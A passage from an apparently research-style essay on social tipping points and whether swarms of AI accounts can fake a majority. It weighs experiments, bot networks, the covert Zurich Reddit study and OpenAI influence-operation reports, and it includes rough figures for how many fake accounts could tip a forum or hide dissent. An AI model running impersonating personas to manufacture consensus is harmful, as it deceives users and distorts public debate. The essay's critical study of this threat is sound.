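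Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. It also made success harder to predict, because the eight worlds began identically and ended with different hits. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th on this measure came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more prominent, the differences between worlds grew.

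A persuader who studied the winning song in one Music Lab world would learn little about how to win in the next. Political change is harder to study than Music Lab's songs because a country goes through each crisis only once. If Music Lab had run only one world, the researchers would have seen a clear winner and could easily have explained why it deserved to win.

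## Can AI agents fake a majority, and does it move people?

Visitors to Music Lab saw true download counts, but someone who controls many accounts could show people false ones. A chatbot that argues with people tries to change what they think, while fake accounts can change what they see as the norm. This matters in threshold models because people respond to how many others they believe are acting, even if they are wrong.

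In the earlier example of a population with an average threshold of 25%, about 4% of people act, and the rest would follow if everyone came to believe that more than 8.6% were acting. A constant exaggeration could be much smaller and still tip the population. If everyone always overestimates participation by one percentage point, the effect is the same as lowering every threshold by one point. A lasting exaggeration of about 0.3 points would therefore tip this population, and one of about 15 points would tip the population with an average threshold of 40%. The fake accounts could then disappear, because by then nearly everyone would see real people acting.

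In Centola's naming game, an experiment on tipping, the committed minority were secretly working for the researchers. An AI-run account could hold to one position just as firmly. If a quarter of a community were enough, as in that game, about 330 equally active fake accounts could tip a forum with 1,000 human members.

Fake accounts can post invented opinions and promises to act, but they can't fill a square that people can see is empty. The experiment with Hong Kong students found that a larger crowd doesn't always attract people.

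### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Their main fear is synthetic consensus, the false appearance of wide agreement. Agents posing as members of different communities could all express the same view, making agreement seem to cross political divides. People would then treat posts from many accounts run by one operator as independent evidence.

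Some of what the article describes had already happened. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. AI-written text had shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda had copied articles across hundreds of domains that few people visited, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data.

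None of this is evidence that a swarm has created a false majority, or that a false majority would change what people do. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call both "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms rank, moderate and make money from posts. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms.

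Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist who co-wrote the *Science* article, is more alarmed. In a 2026 article in Stuff, he described "fox8", a network of more than a thousand X accounts that his research team found in 2023. Its AI-written conversations led X's recommendation system to show the posts to more people, and the accounts gained many followers. The team spotted them only because some had posted a chatbot's refusal messages by mistake. Marcus adds in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that in July 2024 the US Department of Justice disrupted a Russia-linked bot farm with 968 accounts that impersonated Americans.

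These cases show that AI accounts can pass as human and that some attract an audience. But fox8 was promoting cryptocurrency scams, and nobody measured opinions in either case. The disagreement between Menczer and the October paper is partly about what counts as a swarm. Coordinated AI accounts exist, but nobody has documented a swarm with all five properties in the definition operating on a large scale.

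### A simulated network

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) simulated a social network infiltrated by bots. Each person in the model sees a short feed and either posts something new or reposts an item from the feed, favoring items that look more appealing. Bots post worthless items that can look appealing. The researchers varied how many bots people followed, how appealing the bots' posts looked, and whether the bots sought out people with many followers.

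The average quality of posts depended most on how many bots people followed. It dropped abruptly once each person followed about 1% of the bots, and beyond that point making the bots' posts more attractive did little further harm. Targeting popular people was slightly more harmful than choosing followers at random when people followed few bots. It was less harmful when they followed many, because the worthless posts then piled up in a few popular people's feeds.

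That 1% is the share of the bots that a person follows, not the bots' share of the population, so it can't be compared with the quarter in the naming game. The model tracks the quality of what people see and repost. The people in it have no opinions to change, and they can't form beliefs about what the majority thinks or stop following a bot. Menczer's argument that an infiltrated group would see an illusion of agreement and conform to it is plausible, but the simulation did not test it. The bots followed simple rules and didn't use language models, so the results don't depend on how well AI writes.

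### Groups of AI agents and people

Two experiments from 2026 put people in groups with several AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people from Britain and the United States discuss questions in a group chat with three copies of GPT-4o. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, only one did. In the third, only one agent disagreed at first, and the other two joined it during the conversation.

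On factual questions, people's opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. They moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than in the gradual condition, depending on the stage of the conversation. On questions of value, such as which policy is better, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This limits how far the result applies to politics, where many disputes are about values.

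Other features of the experiment weaken the result. The researchers measured how far opinions moved in either direction, and some people moved away from the agents' position. When the researchers took direction into account, the extra effect of a united group fell just short of statistical significance. Three opponents also make more arguments than one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hearing more arguments from that of being outnumbered.

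Participants' explanations suggest that a fake majority can fail to persuade people if it looks staged. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view. In the gradual condition, some became more confident as the agents converged, while others suspected that the agents' unexplained changes of mind were staged.

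Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. Members met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure, saw each other's sentence and earned more when the two were more similar. The people knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many agents there were. The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of all members' final descriptions, where identical sentences score 1.

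| Share of agents | People | Agents | Groups | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, more agents made agreement harder, and a large majority of agents restored it, but around the agents' way of describing the figure. People in the mostly human group described the figure as something like a sitting rabbit. In the group with 18 agents, the shared description listed triangles and squares, and the people in it said they agreed with it less. Yet they had become more willing to adopt a partner's wording when they thought the partner was an AI, whereas people in the groups with fewer agents had resisted doing so.

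Each row of the table comes from a single group. The researchers report very small p-values, but these treat group members as independent, although the game is designed for them to influence one another. With only one all-human group, we can't tell how much agreement normally varies between groups, so the rise at 12.5% could easily be chance. The fall in the middle is better supported, because agreement was also low in two more groups where a third of the members were agents, instructed to be more accommodating or more stubborn. Agreement reached 0.73 in another group whose agents used a weaker model, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

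The agents had no instructions to push any view. They shaped the outcome because copies of one model begin with similar descriptions and change them less than people do, much like the language models in the naming game that leaned towards certain words. An operator who gave the agents a goal could probably influence the result more. But the participants were students paid to match their partners, and had no reason to care how anyone described the figure. Someone who already held a view about immigration would have much less to gain from giving way.

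### Hidden accounts and visible comments

Field experiments come closer to the conditions a swarm would face. *Can AI Change Your View*, an unpublished study by researchers at the University of Zurich, placed AI-written comments in a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post opinions for others to challenge. Someone who changes their mind, even partly, can award the commenter a mark called a delta. Over four months, the researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts without revealing that they were using AI.

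Depending on the version, 9% to 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. No user said they suspected the comments came from an AI. If this held elsewhere, the accounts in a swarm could pass as people.

The figures deserve little weight as estimates of persuasion. A delta shows that someone publicly conceded a point in a forum where conceding is polite, not how far their opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The researchers assigned posts at random to different versions of the AI, but the human comments came from whoever chose to reply, including people who made little effort. They also discarded the 583 of 1,061 posts that had been deleted, and deletion may be related to how a discussion went.

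The study's ethical problems also limit its use. The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and for one version the researchers used another AI to infer posters' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had written. A university ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the forum when it ended, but other teams can't responsibly repeat an experiment like this to check the results. The short, unpublished account also leaves out much of the information needed to judge the study. Because the study tested single arguments, it can't show whether a crowd of accounts is more persuasive than one.

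Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested the effect of visible disagreement more rigorously, though without AI. They advertised a racial justice organisation's posts to about a million Facebook users and randomly varied which two comments from real users appeared underneath. Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks on the link by 15%. Both numbers were very small to begin with, so the increase in clicks was only about one extra person in 3,000.

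In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organisation by 7.2%. Supportive comments had little effect on attitudes in the survey or on engagement in the Facebook experiment. Fake critical comments under someone else's post may therefore have more effect than fake supportive ones. Donati and Song think this is mainly because disagreement draws attention away from the post, but readers may also have learned something about what others think. Because the researchers hid all new comments on Facebook to stop users influencing one another, the Facebook experiment could not have detected a cascade.

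Simple signals of approval did even less in another experiment on Reddit. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that looked like people or bots gave users symbolic awards. The awards did not make users more active or influential, and sometimes made them less so when a bot said the award came from a lottery. Oda and colleagues caution that users who resist such signals may not resist accounts that hold a conversation.

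### Russian accounts in 2016

The best-known attempt to pose as ordinary citizens reached very few people often enough to matter. During the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to surveys they answered before and during the campaign.

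Roughly 32 million Americans may have had at least one of the Russian posts in their feeds, but 1% of the users in the study accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents did, so the accounts mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

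Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting. They estimated the effect on Trump's vote at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They stress that the study was observational, so other differences between users could have hidden a causal effect. For opinions, the study could generally rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations, about six times the effect of the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

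The survey also asked people what they thought, but not what they believed other Americans thought. A campaign could have made extreme views seem common without changing people's own views, and the study would have missed that effect. The study covered only Twitter. Eady and colleagues add that an operation can succeed through the reaction it provokes, for instance if the news of Russian interference reduced Americans' faith in their elections.

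Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this study and argue that the Russian campaign was limited by how much its human staff could do. AI would remove some of those limits, since it can write far more posts and vary them, but it would not necessarily remove the competition for attention. If the campaign had put ten times as many posts in people's feeds, it would only have matched the politicians.

### How far known AI operations have spread

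AI companies publish reports on the influence operations they find among their users. OpenAI rates each operation on a six-level scale by how far it spreads beyond its own accounts. According to The Decoder, no operation in an early report passed the second level or attracted much real interaction. Another operation, which spread false claims about ChatGPT users' data, stayed on one platform. OpenAI placed it at the lowest level because most of its posts had little or no visible engagement.

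OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a reason for such failures. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered much more than the AI's writing. So AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but producing them was not the main obstacle.

Later operations went further. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described an invented research institute whose social media posts got few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of level three. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under false names.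 According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operation was the first level-five operation that OpenAI had disrupted.

The Russian operation centred on another fake research organisation and did not depend on a crowd of AI accounts. The organisation had hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what it published was their own research, not AI text. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, who would want to read about success, so some of the evidence for the operation's impact may be exaggerated.

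These ratings measure spread, not persuasion, so even a level-five operation might have changed few minds. The sample is also skewed, because OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and a careful operation might avoid detection or use a model that anyone can download. The reports are therefore good evidence that AI text alone doesn't bring an audience, but weaker evidence that no larger operation exists.

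### Tipping, noise or distrust

A false majority could tip a real population if people cared about matching others, could not check the numbers and did not suspect a trick. No experiment or known operation has combined these conditions outside a laboratory. The tactic would have the best chance in small, brief situations, such as in a local community with few active members, or when a rumour spreads about what other depositors are doing at a weak bank. In a national argument, the fake accounts would have to compete with news organisations, politicians and friends.

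A false majority might also work through a few influential readers. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues discuss this possibility in African countries, where many people are offline but journalists, officials and religious leaders are not. If those leaders and journalists judge public opinion by social media, they may report an invented consensus to a radio audience that never saw the fake accounts. The same could happen in richer countries when reporters or politicians judge what voters want by online reaction.

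Rival operations' fake accounts don't cancel out, even if their arguments might. Suppose 1,000 real people discuss an issue and 50 of them hold a fringe view. If each side adds 1,000 fake accounts, the fringe view has 1,050 voices out of 3,000, so its visible share rises from 5% to 35%. Equal numbers of fake accounts make a dispute look closer to an even split, which favours the smaller side. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning swarms could balance malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civility and honest groups can't use impersonation.

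The calculation assumes that people believe the accounts are real. As they learn that many are fake, they may stop treating online numbers as evidence, whichever side the accounts support. This would also weaken real movements. At the 4% equilibrium in the earlier example, the slope was 0.72 and the social multiplier was 3.6. If people responded half as strongly to what they saw others doing, the slope would fall to 0.36 and the multiplier to about 1.6.

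Distrust would not stop every cascade. People might rely more on signals that are hard to fake, such as a crowd in the street or what a friend tells them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say that users are already moving to private groups. A change might take hold in one such group but not spread to the next, as with the like-minded circles in the models by Efferson and colleagues.

Some evidence supports each part of this account. In the groups Chen, Liu and colleagues ran, people were less willing to copy partners they thought were AI, except where agents were the large majority. Some of Lee and Lee's participants resisted when they suspected coordination. But no study has measured whether general suspicion makes people less likely to join a real protest or campaign. On present evidence, I expect noise and some distrust to be far more common than tipping.

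### Flooding to prevent a cascade

A government that fears protest would benefit from distrust, and it can also use fake accounts to make opposition look rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts about a government are critical. If the government adds 1,000 loyal posts, the visible share of criticism falls from 20% to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. In the population with an average threshold of 24%, where nearly everyone would eventually act, the movement would stop at 4% if participation looked one percentage point lower than it is.

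Preventing a cascade is easier than starting one. Someone who wants people to act must convince them that others will too, but a government that wants them to stay at home only has to leave them unsure. People don't need to believe the pro-government posts for this to work, because even citizens who know that half the accounts are fake can't tell how many of their neighbours share their views.

The February 2026 report describes a broadly similar effort. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff using thousands of fake accounts across many platforms to silence critics in China and abroad, with the help of locally run AI models and older methods such as intimidation. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these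 claims, but nobody has measured whether the effort reduced dissent. According to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, the Ethiopian state also organises online campaigns, to promote the government's account of events and mobilise supporters.

Flooding hides opposition only where people learn about one another's views online. The Leipzig marchers could see the size of the crowd for themselves. To hide that opposition, a government would have to stop people from gathering or from seeing the crowd.

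## What evidence would show a tipping point and not noise?

The main experiments on AI persuasion could not have detected a tipping point, because they treated so few people that hardly anyone would have had a contact whose views changed. In the eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues gave the covert chatbot to 1,422 of the nearly 5 million voters they had emailed, or about 0.03%. Someone with ten close contacts among those voters had about a 0.3% chance of knowing one treated person, and about four chances in a million of knowing two.

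Suppose 4% of people in each of two countries take part in a protest movement. In the first country, people ignore what others do. The second is the population from the earlier example, which has an average threshold of 25% and tips if everyone's threshold falls by one point. In both, a conversation with an AI raises a person's chance of taking part from 4% to 4.8%. Researchers hold the conversation with 1,500 scattered people in each country and compare them with 1,500 others who don't have it. In both countries, they should find about 72 participants in the treated group and 60 in the other, a difference of 0.8 points with a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

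A trial would need about 11,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and it would still give the same result in both countries. If the AI then talked to everybody, participation would rise to 4.8% in the first country and nearly 100% in the second.

Statisticians call it "interference" when treating one person changes another person's outcome. An experiment on 1,500 scattered people has almost none, so it measures the direct effect correctly but can't measure anything else. When researchers treat many people who know one another, the effect can spread to untreated people and make the message look weaker than it is. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the opposite error. If a training scheme helps some people take jobs that others would have had, trained people do better than untrained people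 although the number of jobs hasn't changed. A protest campaign could have the same problem if, as in the Hong Kong experiment, some people stay at home because they expect others to go.

### Three explanations for a rise

If participation in a movement rises during an AI campaign, the rise could be noise, meaning chance or some unrelated event. The effects could also be additive, meaning the AI persuaded people one at a time and the total is the sum of those individual effects. Or the AI could have started a cascade.

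| Evidence | Noise | Additive effects | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation as the treated share rises | No consistent change | Rises in proportion | Rises slowly, then jumps |
| Untreated neighbours | No consistent change | No change | Change almost as much as treated people after the jump |
| After the campaign stops | Nothing to persist | Fades as each person's change fades | Stays high |
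| Private and public opinion | No consistent change | Shift by similar amounts | Often far apart beforehand, until public opinion suddenly catches up |

A change among untreated neighbours shows that people influence one another, but it doesn't show a tipping point. With a social multiplier of 2, neighbours would change too, yet participation would still rise roughly in proportion to the treated share. Persistence is also ambiguous, because a new habit or law can sustain behaviour without a cascade. A stronger test would be to reduce the campaign gradually. If there is hysteresis, participation will stay high even after campaigning falls well below the level at which participation first jumped.

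The gap between private and public opinion matters only for cascades in which people hide their views, and a bank run can happen without such a gap. The jump is the most specific sign of a tipping point, but it has to occur in several places when a similar share of people has been treated, because a single town can have a large protest for many reasons.

### Treating different shares of different communities

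Researchers can look for the jump directly with a saturation design. They choose communities that have little contact with one another, such as villages, randomly decide what share of each community to treat, and then randomly choose which members to treat. At the end they measure everyone, including people they did not treat. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran worked out the statistical logic of this design in 2008, and Baird and colleagues connected it to the methods economists commonly use.

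Suppose researchers have 80 towns, each with 500 adults. They treat nobody in 20 of the towns, 10% of adults in another 20, 25% in another 20 and 50% in the last 20. The treatment is a conversation with an AI about joining a local movement. These invented results show the percentage of each group who join.

| Treated share | Treated people | Untreated people | Whole town | Change from untreated towns |
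|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 4% | 4% | – |
| 10% | 14% | 5% | 5.9% | 1.9 points |
| 25% | 16% | 7% | 9.3% | 5.3 points |
| 50% | 55% | 46% | 50.5% | 46.5 points |

A researcher who compared treated with untreated people in the same town would find a nine-point difference whatever share of the town was treated, and would miss the jump. Comparing untreated people across towns reveals it, because their participation rises by one point, then three, then 42.

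The results also give the social multiplier. If a conversation directly moves nine people in 100, treating 10% of a town should add 0.9 points. The actual change is 1.9, so the multiplier is about 2.1. It is 2.3 when researchers treat 25% of the town and 10.3 at 50%. A steady multiplier suggests ordinary influence between neighbours, while a sudden increase suggests that some towns have tipped.

Averaging across towns can hide a tipping point. If half the towns with the same treated share tip and half don't, the average looks like a moderate effect. Researchers should therefore plot each town separately and look for two clusters with few towns in between.

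### Why saturation experiments are expensive

People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so 500 people from one town provide much less information than 500 people from 500 towns. Suppose that 5% of the variation in joining in the example is between towns. By Baird and colleagues' formula, researchers with 20 towns at each treated share could detect an effect on untreated people only if it were about four points or more. They would easily see the jump of 42 points but would probably miss the earlier effects of one and three points. Measuring ten times as many people in each town would narrow the margin of error by less than 2%. Detecting the one-point effect would take about 1,250 towns.

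The best experimental design for measuring steady influence between neighbours is a poor one for finding a tipping point. Baird and colleagues show that, to estimate a straight-line effect, researchers should treat one share of people in some communities and a second share in others, with the two shares equally far from 50% and at least 71 points apart, such as 14% and 86%. With only those two shares, researchers couldn't tell a jump from a steep straight line. To find a jump, they need to test several shares in between, which leaves fewer communities at each share.

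When communities are few, the usual statistical formulas become unreliable. In *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) instead reshuffle the treated shares among communities to calculate how often a result at least as large as the observed one would appear if those shares had no effect on untreated people. With two communities at 60% and two at 20%, there are only six possible assignments, so even the most extreme result would appear by chance one time in six. With four communities at each share, there are 70 assignments, and the chance falls to 1.4%. They also offer a test of whether untreated people's outcomes ever fall as the treated share rises, which would help detect the reversal seen in Hong Kong.

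All these methods assume that people in one community don't affect people in another. That is reasonable for remote villages but doubtful for towns whose residents use the same social networks. Researchers also can't make people use a chatbot. The covert instructions in the eight-week experiment raised the share of people who heard an argument by 51 percentage points, so offering such a chatbot to half a town would expose only about a quarter of the town to the argument.

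The timing of a survey also matters, because an early one could find only a modest effect in communities that later tip. Suppose researchers lowered the thresholds of half the people by one percentage point in large communities where the average threshold is 25%. Participation would be only about 6% after ten rounds of people reacting to one another and 9% after 20, but nearly 100% after 27.

*Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) notes that researchers have run saturation experiments on cash transfers, school vouchers, help with finding jobs, and loans. The large AI persuasion experiments all randomised people individually. The experiment that varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24 was structured like a saturation experiment, but it had only one group at most shares.

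### Experiments that measured spread

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss et al., 2012) reports one of the largest tests of political influence between friends, run on Facebook on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections. About 60 million adults saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote, let them click a button to announce that they had voted, and showed pictures of friends who had already clicked. About 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

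The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the message without them had no effect. Each close friend who received the message also raised a user's likelihood of voting by 0.22 points. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and 280,000 more through close friends, which implies a social multiplier of about 5.7.

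That number is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. If the message had not affected friends at all, chance alone would usually have produced an estimate between −0.18 and 0.17 points per friend, so 0.22 is only slightly outside the range of noise. The experiment also sent the message to 98% of users, so nearly all of a typical user's friends had received it. It in effect measured what happens when one close friend out of about ten misses the message, and the total effect was calculated by multiplying by ten. This works only if each friend adds the same amount, whereas a tipping point requires some friends to add more than others.

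A multiplier of 5.7 could come from a population close to tipping, with a slope of 0.82 by the formula 1/(1 − s), or from one step of influence that then stopped. If each new voter had brought in 4.7 others in every round, the original 60,000 would have led to about 28 million new voters in the fourth round. The share of voting-age Americans who voted rose by only 0.6 points between the 2006 and 2010 elections, which is equivalent to about 1.4 million people. The influence probably didn't spread from vote to vote. Of every 1,000 people who saw the message with pictures, only about four voted because of it, but 200 clicked the button, and their friends could have responded to those clicks.

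Many of the same researchers repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found a direct effect of 0.24 points and an effect of 0.10 points on each of about five close friends. That is roughly two extra voters for each person the message moved directly, or a multiplier of about 3. The interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points, so even if the figure for friends were exact, there could be anywhere from about one to 17 extra voters for each person moved directly. In a separate part of the experiment, showing people feed posts about friends who had voted had no detectable effect on the close friends of the people who saw them.

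A trial in Honduras properly varied the share of households treated. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, assigned 176 isolated villages to have 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their households receive 22 months of home visits about the health of mothers and babies. They then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among 24,702 villagers, in both visited and unvisited households.

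Only 33 of the 117 measures clearly improved in households that received visits, and 18 showed a clear effect on other households. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, and some effects reached friends of friends. For some measures, treating about a third of households worked as well as treating all. In villages where every household received visits, 98.7% of people ended up believing that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child. The figure was the same in villages where 32% of households, chosen at random, received visits.

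Airoldi and Christakis expected adoption to speed up once the treated share passed a critical threshold, and they report that the share needed varied between measures. Treating a third of households worked as well as treating all of them, but that isn't evidence of a tipping point, because nearly everybody who might change may already have done so. With only 11 villages in most groups, the trial could also easily have missed a difference between two groups. The final survey came shortly after the visits ended, so it can't show whether the new behaviour would persist without them.

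Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, tested whether a second friend adds more than the first. In a nationwide marketing experiment, they randomly varied whether people had one or two friends who were encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. If each friend independently had a 10% chance of winning someone over, two friends would have a 19% chance. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026), adoption among people with several active friends exceeded this kind of prediction. The same paper mentions an experiment with coordinated Twitter bots that also favoured reinforcement. Reinforcement contributes to tipping points, but a product can spread this way and still level off at a small share of the population.

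Together, these experiments are strong evidence that people don't decide alone. They include no example of a community that suddenly tipped, but none of them tested behaviour that becomes safer as more people join in.

### How close is a population to tipping?

To find out whether a population is near a tipping point, a researcher could start by measuring perceived norms, asking people privately for their own view and then how many others they think share it. Landgren and colleagues describe a survey in which 80% to 90% of Americans underestimated public support for climate policies, often by 20 points or more.

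A wide gap between actual and perceived support can have harmless causes. Unsure people tend to guess closer to 50%, so a large majority looks smaller than it is and a small minority looks larger. For example, Americans overestimate support for political violence. This tendency only pulls guesses towards 50%, so it can't explain why the average guess of support for a carbon tax is below half when most people support one. But it could create a gap of several points on a subject that nobody is afraid to discuss. A gap is therefore more informative when people also say they would face consequences for expressing their view.

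If people fear the interviewer, their "private" answer may be false as well. A list experiment avoids this problem. Researchers ask half the sample how many of four harmless statements they agree with, without asking which ones. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would like the government to fall". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10% admit it when an interviewer asks directly, about 20% are hiding their view.

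List experiments protect people by not recording which statements each person agrees with, but this makes the estimates imprecise. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of about one statement, the 30% estimate would have a margin of error of about nine points. A direct question to all 2,000 would have a margin of about two. List experiments could therefore reveal a large hidden opposition but not a drift of a few points towards a tipping point.

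Neither method shows what people would do if others acted. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, estimated this by having about 300 people make a series of choices among energy policies and 300 others among messaging apps. The options differed in cost, features and the percentage of peers who already supported or used them. From these choices, the researchers calculated how strongly each person resisted an option and how much other people's support mattered to them. The threshold is the first number divided by the second. If someone's resistance is 3 units and each ten percentage points of peer support offsets 1 unit, their threshold is 30%.

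People's choice depended on the level of support in only 20% of the combinations of person and policy, compared with 61% of the combinations of person and app. In the rest, people would accept or reject the option whatever others did. If the levels of support at which people switched (their thresholds) were spread evenly, one more point of support would bring in 0.2 points of new supporters for a policy and 0.6 for an app. Those supporters would bring in others, for a total gain of 1.25 points for a policy and about 2.6 for an app, and neither would have a tipping point. One could still exist if thresholds were bunched together. If 20% of people had thresholds between 40% and 50%, each extra point of support in that range would bring in two more.

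The estimated thresholds were better than random ones at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the estimate. That is a weak test, and the choices were hypothetical. People would find it harder to say whether they would join a dangerous protest if 30% of their neighbours did, because few have faced that decision. A better check would be to estimate thresholds in many communities, publish a forecast of which would tip, and then run a saturation experiment in them.

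Changing what people believe about others and then recording what they do gives the most direct estimate, as the Saudi and Hong Kong experiments did. But this measures the response near the current level of participation, and the response at higher levels may be very different.

### Do populations give any warning?

Ecologists have looked for signs that a lake or fishery is about to change state, and the same mathematics applies to threshold models. Suppose some event temporarily raises participation above its equilibrium. In each round, the extra participation shrinks to s times its previous size, where s is the slope. As the population approaches a tipping point, the slope approaches 1, so disturbances last longer and accumulate. This table shows the effect in populations whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 points.

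| Average threshold | Slope | Rounds until half of a disturbance has gone | Size of ordinary fluctuations, compared with a population where nobody reacts to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01 | Less than 1 | 1.0 times |
| 25% | 0.72 | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
| 24.7% | 0.90 | 6.3 | 2.3 times |

Someone watching weekly protest numbers could therefore look for larger swings and slower recovery after each surge. But these signs are weak even in this simple model, where fluctuations are only 1.4 times their normal size when the population is a third of a percentage point from tipping.

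False alarms would be common, because swings also grow when the news is more eventful, interest takes longer to fade when a story lasts longer, and fake accounts can produce bursts of activity. Detecting the signs requires a long, consistent record and a population that approaches the tipping point slowly. A sudden push gives no warning, as when depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank within two days.

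Because sudden changes are rare, even a good alarm would usually be wrong when it went off. Suppose ten such changes occur in 1,000 country-years, and an alarm catches eight of them but also goes off in 10% of quiet years. It would go off 107 times, and about one in 13 of those alarms would be correct. The alarm would still help in deciding where to run surveys, since it raises the estimated chance of a sudden change from 1% to about 7%.

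### Finding the cause afterwards

Suppose a government falls within weeks, and AI accounts had been active beforehand. Investigators would first want the exposure records held by platforms and AI companies, which show who saw or talked to the AI and when. But people who saw the messages may already have differed from those who didn't, especially if an operator aimed the messages at people likely to act.

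Friends tend to be alike, which makes it hard to tell whether one influenced another. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes the controversy over a study that found people were more likely to become obese after a friend, sibling or spouse did. Data of that kind can't separate influence from similarity. Another study it cites found that similarity could account for at least half of the adoptions of a social media app. So a record showing that protesters' friends also saw AI posts would, by itself, be weak evidence of influence.

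An AI campaign that began after participation started rising can't have triggered the rise. If the campaign came first, investigators still have to rule out other events of the same week, such as a price rise or a police shooting. More detailed records of who joined and when would help, because if the AI caused the change, participation should rise first among people it reached and then among their contacts, instead of everywhere at once.

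Investigators also need comparison regions where the AI was absent for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a network failure or a language it handled badly. The studies of Rwandan radio and the Russian social network used accidents of geography and history in this way. But a successful cascade weakens the comparison by spreading into those regions. If everyone is protesting by the end, the regions no longer differ, and investigators can learn only from the order in which the protests started.

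Accounts that reuse wording, post at the same moments or connect through the same equipment may have a single operator. Finding them shows that the accounts were fake, but not that they changed the outcome. In the population with an average threshold of 25%, everybody joins if participation appears to pass 8.6%. Fake accounts that made participation look like 10% would have been decisive if 7% were really taking part, but if 9% were, the movement would have succeeded without them. Investigators could distinguish these cases only if someone had measured thresholds and perceived norms before the event.

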